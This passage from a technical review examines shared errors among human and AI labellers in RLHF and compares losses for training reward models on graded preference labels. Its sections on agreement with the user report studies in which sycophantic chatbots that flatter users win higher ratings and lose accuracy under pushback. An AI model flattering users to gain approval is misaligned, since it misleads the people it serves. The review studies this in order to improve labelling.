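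Studies of AI judges have measured the problem more directly, because benchmarks supply the correct answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from 2024 and 2025 decide whether one sentence follows from another. On three datasets, the effective number of judges was between 2.2 and 2.5. On one of the datasets, the models were wrong 9.1% of the time when all nine agreed, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

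Kohli also estimates that ten human labels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, which implies a ρ of 0.08 to 0.16. This is weak evidence about shared human errors. The study treats the majority verdict of 100 people as correct, so a mistake that most people make counts as the right answer. It also draws the ten labels independently from the 100 people's answers to each item, so the correlation comes only from some items being harder than others.

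*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives a similar ceiling on the effective size of a panel of AI judges, for judges that are equally accurate and whose errors have a common positive correlation. When judges agree, the label may be correct or the judges may share a bias. The quality-control method in *JABER* (2026) considers both explanations and updates the probability of each as more judgments arrive. More judgments from the same kind of judge may not show which explanation is right, so a labelling team needs some evidence that doesn't depend on its labellers' agreement.

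### Editing one feature at a time

One way to get such evidence is to change a single feature of a response and see whether labellers' preferences change. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite responses to be longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. They showed people 100 pairs for each feature and took the majority of three judgments per pair. On average, the features had a slight negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.12). So when padding or jargon is the main difference between two responses, people don't generally prefer the response with more of it.

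People preferred list formatting more strongly in the edited pairs than in ordinary preference data. In a sample of the ordinary data, annotators chose the structured response in 65.5% of the pairs where only one response was structured. The corresponding figure for jargon was 54.4%.

The 65.5% gives a rough value of ρ. If the structured responses were otherwise no better than the others, and a comparison has noise of √2·σ, formatting raises labellers' ratings by about 0.56σ. If half of all responses have lists, this shared error has a variance of 0.08σ², and ρ is about 0.07. With this one preference, the average rating from any number of labellers would be no more accurate than the average from about 14 independent ones. That limit hardly affects a team with three labellers per response, but it matters when the team pools thousands of ratings to learn what people think of lists.

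Estimates of the effect of length vary widely. *JudgmentBench* includes 300 comparisons in which the lower-quality document was rewritten to reverse which of the two was longer. It estimates that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better document was associated with its length, but cautions that this isn't necessarily a bias, because a thorough legal analysis may have to be long. By contrast, in the preference data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen responses were on average only 2.87 words longer than rejected ones and had a slightly more positive tone.

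There is less evidence about confident tone. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's public site for comparing chatbots, warns that users may favour longer, more confident and emoji-filled answers, but doesn't measure this. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people accepted an AI system's correct statements 18 percentage points less often when the system hedged according to its own uncertainty. The difference was not statistically significant, and accepting a statement isn't the same as preferring it. A labelling team could test the effect by removing the hedges from 200 responses and having labellers compare each pair of versions once. The standard error would be about 3.5 percentage points, so a 60% preference for one version should be detectable.

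### Agreement with the user

Several experiments have tested whether people favour sycophantic AI systems, ones that flatter or agree with the user. In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses 9% higher. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice.

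In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot. The version told to put accuracy before agreement averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the version without special instructions. The gap was 0.64 points after adjusting for other variables. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the accuracy-first version ended up correct 82% of the time and the version without special instructions 60%. If the 0.64-point satisfaction gap were an error shared by all raters, it would be large enough to move a response's average rating to the neighbouring option, however many people rated it.

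The accuracy instructions also changed the chatbot's manner, so Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked how the chatbot did it. They also found that making the ordinary chatbot more sycophantic didn't significantly raise its ratings. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) even seemed to like a more sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one. These results are compatible if ordinary chatbots already agree with users about as much as people want, because people would then mark down a model that agrees less but wouldn't reward one that agrees more.

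Most of these people were rating conversations about their own views. A paid labeller usually reads someone else's conversation and has less reason to enjoy the flattery. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people judged responses to opinions that weren't their own and chose the flattering version only about half the time. Ratings that users give during their own chats may therefore contain more of this error than hired labellers' ratings, although no study here compares the two directly.

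### Checking against verified answers

Some shared errors show up only when someone checks the facts. A summary is faithful if the source supports every sentence in it, but most datasets contain only one human verdict per summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that labellers pass a summary when most of its sentences are right. They had five language models check each sentence in four datasets. Depending on the dataset, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 2% to 40% of the summaries that people had passed as faithful. An annotator then compared 78 of the flagged sentences with the sources and confirmed 61 as errors.

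The annotator checked only summaries that already looked suspicious, so this doesn't give the overall rate of human error, but it does show a kind of error that agreement between labellers would hide. Ten labellers who all skim a summary and find it mostly right will agree that it is faithful. A team can test for this by inserting responses with known factual errors into the labelling job and measuring how much lower they are rated than the correct versions. If one false sentence barely lowers a response's rating, the rating carries little information about accuracy, however high the ICC is.

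Checking every label this way would be too expensive. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) describes a method for choosing which labels to check. The researchers built small trusted sets of comparisons that favour concise or less sycophantic responses. They estimated how much each label in a dataset from Anthropic influences a reward model's results on those sets, and had people relabel the most suspicious pairs.

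### Labellers from a different pool

A second pool of labellers can reveal errors that labellers in the first pool share. Suppose two vendors each supply nine labellers for the same responses, with A/σ = 3 and ρ = 0.2 within each pool. The two pools' averages would have a correlation of 0.97, the apparent reliability, if the shared part were real quality, but only 0.91 if it were an error peculiar to each pool. The test misses errors that both pools share, so it works best when the pools differ in ways that might affect their ratings, such as country, profession or training.

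A gap between two pools of labellers doesn't show which pool is wrong, or whether either is. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for labellers. They may extend the developers' judgments to new cases, provide evidence about facts or public opinion, or have authority to decide how a system should behave because they represent the population. In the first role, labellers err when they depart from what the developers would have said, so the right check is to compare their labels with the developers' own answers. If the labels are evidence about facts, agreement gives some support for their accuracy. But if labellers represent public opinion, disagreement is part of what the team wants to measure, and high agreement may mean that the pool is too narrow. A preference for long answers that most of the public shares but the developers don't is an error in the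 first role and may be a legitimate verdict in the third.

If groups of labellers rate differently, an unbalanced pool adds a shared error. Suppose two groups are equally common in the population and their average ratings of a response differ by one point. If 90% of the labellers come from one group, the pool's mean rating will be off by 0.4 points on average, and adding more labellers in the same proportions won't reduce this error. Weighting the two groups equally removes it but makes the mean noisier.

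Most of the evidence that such groups exist predates the studies of length and flattery. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews work by Sap and colleagues, who showed that annotators' beliefs and identities affect which language they label as toxic. It also cites Santy and colleagues, who found that language datasets and models align more with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. Neither result gives a value of ρ for ratings of chatbot answers.

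### Working conditions as a shared cause

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on another possible cause, the labeller's state of mind while working. They suggest that labellers under prolonged stress, for example from reading about violence or self-harm, may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Labellers at the same vendor often have the same workload and see similar material, so their preferences could shift together.

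In their model, a share f of the labels comes from stressed labellers, whose probability of choosing the comforting response is higher by δ. This raises the average probability by f·δ. With f = 20% and δ = 15 percentage points, a comforting response that would have won 50% of its comparisons wins 53%. This shift remains even if the labellers' errors are independent, because it is a change in the average.

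Correlation also makes the average less precise. In one of their examples, 1,000 labellers work in clusters of 200 with ρ = 0.1 within each cluster, and the effective number of independent labellers is only 48. Under the same assumptions, doubling the size of all five clusters would raise it to 49, while adding five new clusters would raise it to 96. A team that can afford more labellers would therefore do better to spread them over several vendors than to enlarge one, provided that the vendors don't share the same conditions.

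Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no data. Their values for f, δ and ρ are illustrative, and they note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF labellers. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and they found little direct evidence about people who compare model responses. One of their five predictions is that the preference for validating responses grows with a labeller's exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires records that only developers and vendors have.

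A labelling team has such records for its own project and can run part of the audit with little extra work. It can insert the same few response pairs, each with one comforting response and one more measured response, at random points in different labellers' shifts. If labellers choose the comforting response more often after a long run of distressing prompts, their state is affecting the labels. If the rate stays the same, the hypothesis loses support for that workforce, and the team can look for other causes of shared errors.

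## Training a reward model on graded labels

A labeller's grades affect the reward model only through the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The usual Bradley–Terry loss ignores grades. Several other losses use them, each based on a different assumption about what labellers mean by a grade.

### What developers collect and what they keep

The best-documented comparison scales have six to eight options. For Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), labellers picked the better of two responses and called it significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). This gave them eight options, four in each direction, and Meta collected more than a million such comparisons. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset has five-point ratings of single responses. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added comparisons of the same responses with six options,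 three in each direction, and no tie, so that annotators would look for small differences.

Developers often discard some of the preference information they collect. According to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024), Meta again collected four levels of preference strength for Llama 3, but merged the top two and discarded every comparison labelled with either of the bottom two.

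Discarding weak labels can lose information and exaggerate reward differences. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, two responses differ in reward by 1, and a labeller gives a strong label when the perceived difference exceeds 2. Only 32% of labels are then strong. They favour the better response 85% of the time, compared with 73% for all labels, but because they are few, they carry only 58% as much information as the directions of all the labels. Using them alone also raises the estimated difference from 1 to 1.7. Discarding weak labels could still be sensible if they contained many more lapses or shared errors than strong ones.

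*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) describes a reward model trained on comparisons, with an additional term that uses grades of single responses to restrain the fit. Apple's graders disagreed on about 20–30% of the comparisons, usually when the prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure.

Some researchers prefer fewer rating levels. *SoliReward* (2025), on reward models for generated video, argues that multi-level ratings could add noise at the boundaries between levels, and cites a binary checklist on which annotators agreed about 89% of the time. That figure is weak evidence, because equally noisy labellers agree more often when they have fewer options. A pilot in *IntelliAsk* (2026) gives a better reason. Annotators rated research questions from 1 to 5, but after a quarter of the work their answers clustered at 1 and 5, so they were in effect giving binary ratings.

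The rating scales used to train the strongest current models are mostly unknown because, as Lambert notes, developers have not released full training details.

### Five ways to use a grade

Let d be the reward of the response that the labeller preferred minus the reward of the other, and let F(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) be the logistic function. The Bradley–Terry model gives the labeller's choice a probability of F(d), and its loss is

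−log F(d)

which ignores the grade. Llama 2's margin loss subtracts a number m that depends on the grade:

−log F(d − m)

Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better", and smaller margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Meta didn't derive the loss from a model of labellers, but if the labeller's impression of the difference has logistic noise, F(d − m) is the probability that this impression exceeds m. The margin loss therefore treats "slightly better" as if it meant "at least slightly better".

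Wang and colleagues instead multiply the loss by the grade:

−m · log F(d)

with m equal to 1, 2 or 3. This has the same effect as copying a "much better" comparison three times, so it assumes that one such label is worth three "slightly better" ones. If one labeller says that A is much better and another says that B is slightly better, the loss is smallest when the odds are three to one in favour of A, which is a reward difference of 1.1.

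The soft-label loss turns each grade into a probability p that the preferred response really is the better one:

−p · log F(d) − (1 − p) · log F(−d)

The loss is smallest when F(d) = p, so each grade has a target difference of log(p/(1 − p)). Afsharrad and colleagues give example values of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four grades, which makes the targets 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. This loss assumes that a grade measures what share of people would agree. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes estimating p from the votes of several raters instead, so that a 70:30 split becomes a label of 0.7.

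A team with repeated labels can estimate these probabilities by taking all the pairs that one labeller called "slightly better" and counting how often another labeller prefers the same response. In the small retest described earlier, people repeated their own choice in 59% of "slightly better" comparisons and 74% of "much better" ones. Used as soft labels, these rates would give target reward differences of only 0.4 and 1.0. The rates are somewhat too low because the study counted ties as disagreements, but they suggest that soft labels such as 0.75 and 0.95 may be too high.

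The ordered-logit loss of Afsharrad and colleagues uses the threshold model of rating with logistic noise. If a grade covers perceived differences between a and b, the loss is

−log [ F(d − a) − F(d − b) ]

Training fits the thresholds together with the rewards, so nobody has to decide in advance how far apart the grades are. The loss assumes that all labellers share the same thresholds.

Ratings of single responses need a different loss, usually the squared difference between the rating and the predicted reward. This loss treats the steps from 1 to 2 and from 4 to 5 as equal, but labellers may not.

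### One "slightly better" label

To compare the losses, we assume "slightly better" covers perceived differences from 1 to 2, so the ordered-logit thresholds match the larger Llama 2 margins. The next table shows how strongly one such label pushes the reward difference, measured as the negative slope of the loss. Positive values widen the difference and negative values narrow it. The soft label has p = 0.75.

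| Current difference (d) | Bradley–Terry or scaled | Margin | Soft label | Ordered logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.73 | +0.25 | +0.61 |
| 1.5 | +0.18 | +0.38 | −0.07 | 0 |
| 4 | +0.02 | +0.05 | −0.23 | −0.83 |

If the model gives the two responses equal rewards, every loss pushes the rewards apart. The margin loss is then −log F(−1) = 1.31. For the ordered logit, the probability of the label is F(−1) − F(−2) = 0.27 − 0.12 = 0.15, and the loss is 1.90.

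The losses differ most when the model has overestimated the difference. At d = 4, the margin loss has fallen to 0.05 and still pushes the rewards slightly further apart. The ordered-logit loss has risen to 2.63 and pushes them strongly back together, because a labeller who perceived a difference of 4 would have chosen a stronger grade. Unlike the margin and scaled losses, it lets the model learn from a "slightly better" label that a difference is small.

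The top grade has no upper threshold, so its ordered-logit loss is −log F(d − 3), the same as the margin loss. The two losses therefore differ only in how they treat the weaker grades and in who chooses the thresholds.

### The same human labels under three losses

Wang and colleagues compared three of these losses on the same human labels. Three to five annotators judged each pair. The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements and rounded the result to a whole number. They dropped the 10% of pairs on which these three judgements differed by more than two points and the 22% with an average of 0, which left 7,118 pairs.

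Agreement between annotators, measured by a weighted kappa that penalises large disagreements more, was 0.49 before this filtering and 0.88 after it. Much of the increase is automatic because the filter selects judgements that agree, so 0.49 is a better guide to how noisy the annotators were. If we treat it as a reliability, it corresponds to a range-to-noise ratio of about 1.7, close to the 1.5 estimated earlier for chatbot answers.

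Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B reward models on these pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better. The models trained with the Bradley–Terry and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the one trained with the scaled loss scored 92.7. When training started from a model already trained on the helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7 respectively. A model trained on the ratings alone, with a squared-error loss, scored 93.0. They conclude that the format of the labels matters less than whether training uses all the information in them.

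The scaled loss scored higher in both comparisons, but only by about a point, and sampling error alone is about half a point per score. Its advantage may also be unrelated to the size of preferences. Strong labels are more often right about which response is better, so giving them more weight reduces the influence of mistakes. Llama 2's results fit this explanation. Its helpfulness reward model agreed with labellers on 81% of "significantly better" pairs but only 55% of "negligibly better" ones, where chance is 50%.

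The advantage shrank further when Wang and colleagues applied the three losses to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, the scores were 52.8 for the ordinary loss, 52.6 with margins and 52.9 with scaling, each with a confidence interval of roughly ±3.

Other evidence on the margin loss is mixed. Meta found that margins made Llama 2's helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially when the two responses were clearly different, but Lambert notes that Llama 3 dropped them. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tried several losses and found that plain Bradley–Terry gave the best balance across RewardBench's categories. The public Skywork dataset contains only the direction of each preference, so that result is not evidence against grades.

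When two responses in the HelpSteer2 data had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues also found that Bradley–Terry models were relatively weak when trained on comparisons derived from rating differences. A team that plans to use a Bradley–Terry loss should therefore collect comparisons directly.

### Why finer labels should help in theory

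Liu and colleagues asked whether graded labels are better in principle. They represent each label as a number between 0 and 1, for example 0 for "worse", 0.5 for "same" and 1 for "better", and use it as p in the soft-label loss. Their only assumption about labellers is that the labels are unbiased, meaning that if 80% of people prefer the first response, the labels for that pair must average 0.8, however many options the form has. They call this the wisdom of the crowd, after a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was one pound off.

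Under this assumption, finer labels vary less. With two options, a pair that 80% of people prefer one way gets a label of 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest, for a variance of 0.16. With three options, it could get a label of 1 in 60% of cases and 0.5 in 40%, which also averages 0.8 but has a variance of 0.06.

Their main theorem uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit noise. To calculate it, we give the loss on each training example a random plus or minus sign and find the model in the class that makes the average of the signed losses as large as possible. We then average that maximum over many random draws of the signs. When a class fits noise easily, good results on its training data are weaker evidence of good results on new data.

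Liu and colleagues proved that replacing coarse labels with finer ones never increases this complexity, provided that the coarse labels could be produced by randomly rounding the finer ones. For instance, a label of 0.8 can be rounded to 1 with probability 0.8 and to 0 otherwise. The soft-label loss is linear in the label, so the loss for 0.8 equals the average loss over these random roundings. A model trained on the rounded labels can fit the random variation that rounding adds, and training on the original labels avoids this. With unlimited data, both kinds of label lead to the same reward model, so finer labels help only when data is limited.

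They tested this on the Skywork dataset, using a 27-billion-parameter reward model instead of people to label the data. This "oracle" gave each pair a probability, which they rounded at random to two, three or five levels. They trained two small models five times on each kind of label. The next table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench, which differs from the training data. The second column, calculated separately, gives the average label variance if the oracle's probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1.

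| Labels | Average label variance | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 0.167 | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| 3 levels | 0.042 | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| 5 levels | 0.012 | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Oracle probability | 0 | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain comes from adding a third level, as in the earlier calculations of information per rating. On held-out pairs from the Skywork data, Llama's accuracy was almost the same with all four kinds of label, between 93.3% and 93.8%.

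The experiment can't show how many options to give a person, because a model generated the labels. The oracle's probability was always rounded to one of the two nearest levels, so every added level made the labels more precise. A human labeller's noise doesn't shrink when the form has more options, and could grow. The second column drops by a factor of 14 from two levels to five, while under the fixed-noise model four grades are worth at most about 80% more plain comparisons.

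Human labels may also be biased in the sense of the theorem. Suppose labellers answer "same" whenever they perceive a difference between −1 and 1. For a pair whose true difference is 2, the Bradley–Terry probability is 0.88, but their labels would average 0.84. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. This gives the label a numerical meaning, but changes the task from reporting one's own impression to predicting other people's preferences.

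They also varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. Replacing a quarter of the ordinary comparisons with ties raised both models' accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs by about one percentage point. On RewardBench, it raised Gemma's accuracy from 83.2% to 84.9% but left Llama's at about 77%. Ties are therefore worth keeping, at least if the loss can use them. However, the models learned nothing from a dataset made up only of ties, because giving every response the same reward fits it perfectly.

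### Learned thresholds on human labels

Afsharrad and colleagues tested their loss on human grades from HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, which run from −3 to 3. Annotators for HelpSteer2 could not choose 0. The zeros come from averaging annotators who disagreed, so the learned thresholds describe the average of a small panel rather than one person.

If a model puts every training pair in the right interval, the loss has no minimum, because doubling all the rewards and thresholds always lowers it further. Larger rewards with the same noise mean a higher range-to-noise ratio, so a perfect fit to the labels implies that the labellers had no noise. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. Without the penalty, the thresholds kept growing throughout training.

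They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each dataset and tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models. This gives 12 comparisons with three older losses (margin, scaled and soft-label). The ordered logit with symmetric thresholds, where "slightly better" means the same in both directions, had the highest average score in 7 of them. One of the older losses scored highest in 4, and a variant with learned thresholds scored highest in 1.

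Averaged over all 12 comparisons, the symmetric version beat the margin and scaled losses by about 2 points each and soft labels by about 4. Its average lead over the best older loss in each comparison was only 0.2 points. The symmetric version is more dependable, so it benefits teams that can't try every loss, but those that can should expect little gain.

The ordered-logit model can also predict the grade itself. On 448 HelpSteer2 test examples, it predicted the exact level for 29.7% and came within one level for 72.5%. The paper reports about 55% and 85% on validation data from HelpSteer3.

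Always answering 0 would match 22% of the averaged labels in HelpSteer2 exactly and come within one level of about 55%. The model's test results are clearly better than this, though not by a wide margin.

Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to models already trained with the three older losses. These models got at most 16% of levels exactly right and 49% within one level, which is worse than always answering 0. The researchers conclude that thresholds have to be learned during training. But they fitted these thresholds to reward differences on the training examples, which are probably larger than those on new examples, so the thresholds may have been too far apart. A team adding thresholds to an existing reward model can avoid this by fitting them on held-out labels.

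In another comparison, the ordered logit model made 282 errors on RewardBench, while plain Bradley–Terry made 433. When the ordered logit model was wrong, it gave the worse response 0.5 more reward on average, compared with 3.8 for Bradley–Terry. The drop in the number of errors is good evidence for using the grades, but the drop in their size is harder to interpret because the penalty on the thresholds also keeps all of the ordered logit model's rewards small. Dividing each error by the same model's typical reward difference would be fairer.

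### Wrong levels and reversed preferences

The error formula for multi-level signals counts every wrong level equally. Experiments by Afsharrad and colleagues show that this count is a poor predictor of the harm to a reward model. They damaged the HelpSteer2 labels by either moving a label one level up or down at random, or replacing it with any of the seven levels at random, as in a lapse. The next table gives the average score on RewardBench, which was 84.3% with the original labels.

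| Share of labels damaged | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving the labels made roughly nine in ten of them wrong (the rest were already at an end of the scale and stayed there), but the score did not fall. Replacing half the labels at random made only 43% of all labels wrong, because one replacement in seven happens to be correct, but it lowered the score by almost 9 points. The first dataset's level error rate is about twice the second's.

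Reversed preferences harm a reward model most. Moving a label by one level can turn "slightly better" into a tie or "better", but never into "slightly worse". Replacing half the labels at random reverses about 21% of the preferences. The errors from moving labels also mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs, and the model predicted undamaged grades about as well as before.

The first kind of damage moved each label up or down with equal probability, so it introduced no systematic bias. The paper nevertheless calls it a systematic shift and credits the learned thresholds with absorbing it. The experiment did not test labellers who all use strong grades too readily, though learned thresholds should be able to handle them by moving outwards. It also did not test a bias towards whichever response appears second, which would require asymmetric thresholds.

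Human errors fall between one-level shifts and random replacement in severity. At a range-to-noise ratio of 1.5, a labeller picks the worse response in about a quarter of randomly chosen pairs, whereas shifting labels by one level never reverses a preference. But most of the pairs the labeller gets wrong are close in quality, while random replacement also reverses obvious preferences.

Moving 75% of the labels lowered the score by 3.5 points, but moving all of them raised it by 0.3. Chance in training is the most likely explanation, and the paper used a single random seed throughout. A 2-point difference between losses in any one comparison is therefore hard to trust.

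### Noisy ratings in simulated tasks

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, added noise to ratings before training in a way that more closely resembles the labeller model. They worked with simulated robots and driving instead of text, so they knew the true reward. They divided the range of rewards into ten equal parts and gave each short clip of behaviour a rating from 1 to 10. For comparisons, they added noise to the underlying rewards and reversed the label whenever the noise changed the order of the two clips. Labels were therefore reversed more often for clips with similar rewards than for clips with very different ones, as with human labellers.

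The noise was Gaussian, but truncated so that ratings stayed between 1 and 10. With a nominal standard deviation of 5 points, ratings in the middle of the scale have an actual standard deviation of about 2.5, nearly the same as ratings picked at random. A clip that deserves a 10 gets an average rating of about 6.6, since the noise can only lower it. A real labeller whose impression goes off the top of the scale would give a 10, which would make the average about 8. The simulation therefore compresses the scale more than people probably would.

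Besides ratings and comparisons, Metz and colleagues simulated four other kinds of feedback. Demonstrations show good behaviour, and corrections improve on a particular clip. Descriptions score a group of similar situations, and descriptive preferences compare two such groups. The researchers trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, then trained an agent to maximise the rewards from that model.

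Without noise, the two descriptive types of feedback generally produced the best agents, although demonstrations worked best in one swimming task. As noise increased, the reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons lost much of their correlation with the true reward. Those trained on descriptions were more stable. Those trained on demonstrations started with a lower correlation and changed less. Moderate noise sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections, possibly because it kept the reward model from relying on tiny differences between clips.

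The correlation with the true reward also predicted poorly how well the trained agent performed. A team with the resources to train a language model with each loss should compare the results, rather than choose a loss only by how well the reward model predicts labels.

These experiments don't show whether ratings or comparisons suit people better, because the same assumed noise produced both. They also don't show how many levels to offer, because all the ratings had ten. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian noise is a simple assumption and that their comparisons may understate human error, since people also misclick and misunderstand. They recommend fitting the noise to measurements of real people, which a team could get from a pilot with repeated ratings.

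### Comparing grades with plain choices at equal cost

No study from 2026 appears to have compared binary and graded human labels at equal cost. The HelpSteer2 experiments come closest, but their Bradley–Terry models used which response each graded label favoured, so annotators had still spent time grading. Annotators who only had to pick the better response might have labelled more pairs in the same time, or judged them differently.

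A team can mostly determine whether grades justify the extra labelling time by running its own pilot. It first measures how long labellers take to give graded labels and direction-only labels. It then trains two reward models on the graded comparisons, one with the ordered-logit loss and one using only the directions, and repeats this with several amounts of data. If the first model needs 5,000 comparisons to reach an accuracy that the second reaches with 6,500, grades are worth up to 30% more time per comparison. The team should train each model with several random seeds and test it on new pairs judged by several of its labellers, because a public benchmark may reflect different preferences from theirs.

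For this test, it is better to train on each labeller's grade separately than on rounded averages. Wang and colleagues had to drop any pair whose average grade rounded to 0, such as one with two votes of "slightly better" for one response and one for the other. The ordered-logit loss can use all three votes, which indicate that the responses are nearly equal. It can also give each labeller their own thresholds, so that a labeller who says "much better" too easily doesn't inflate the rewards.
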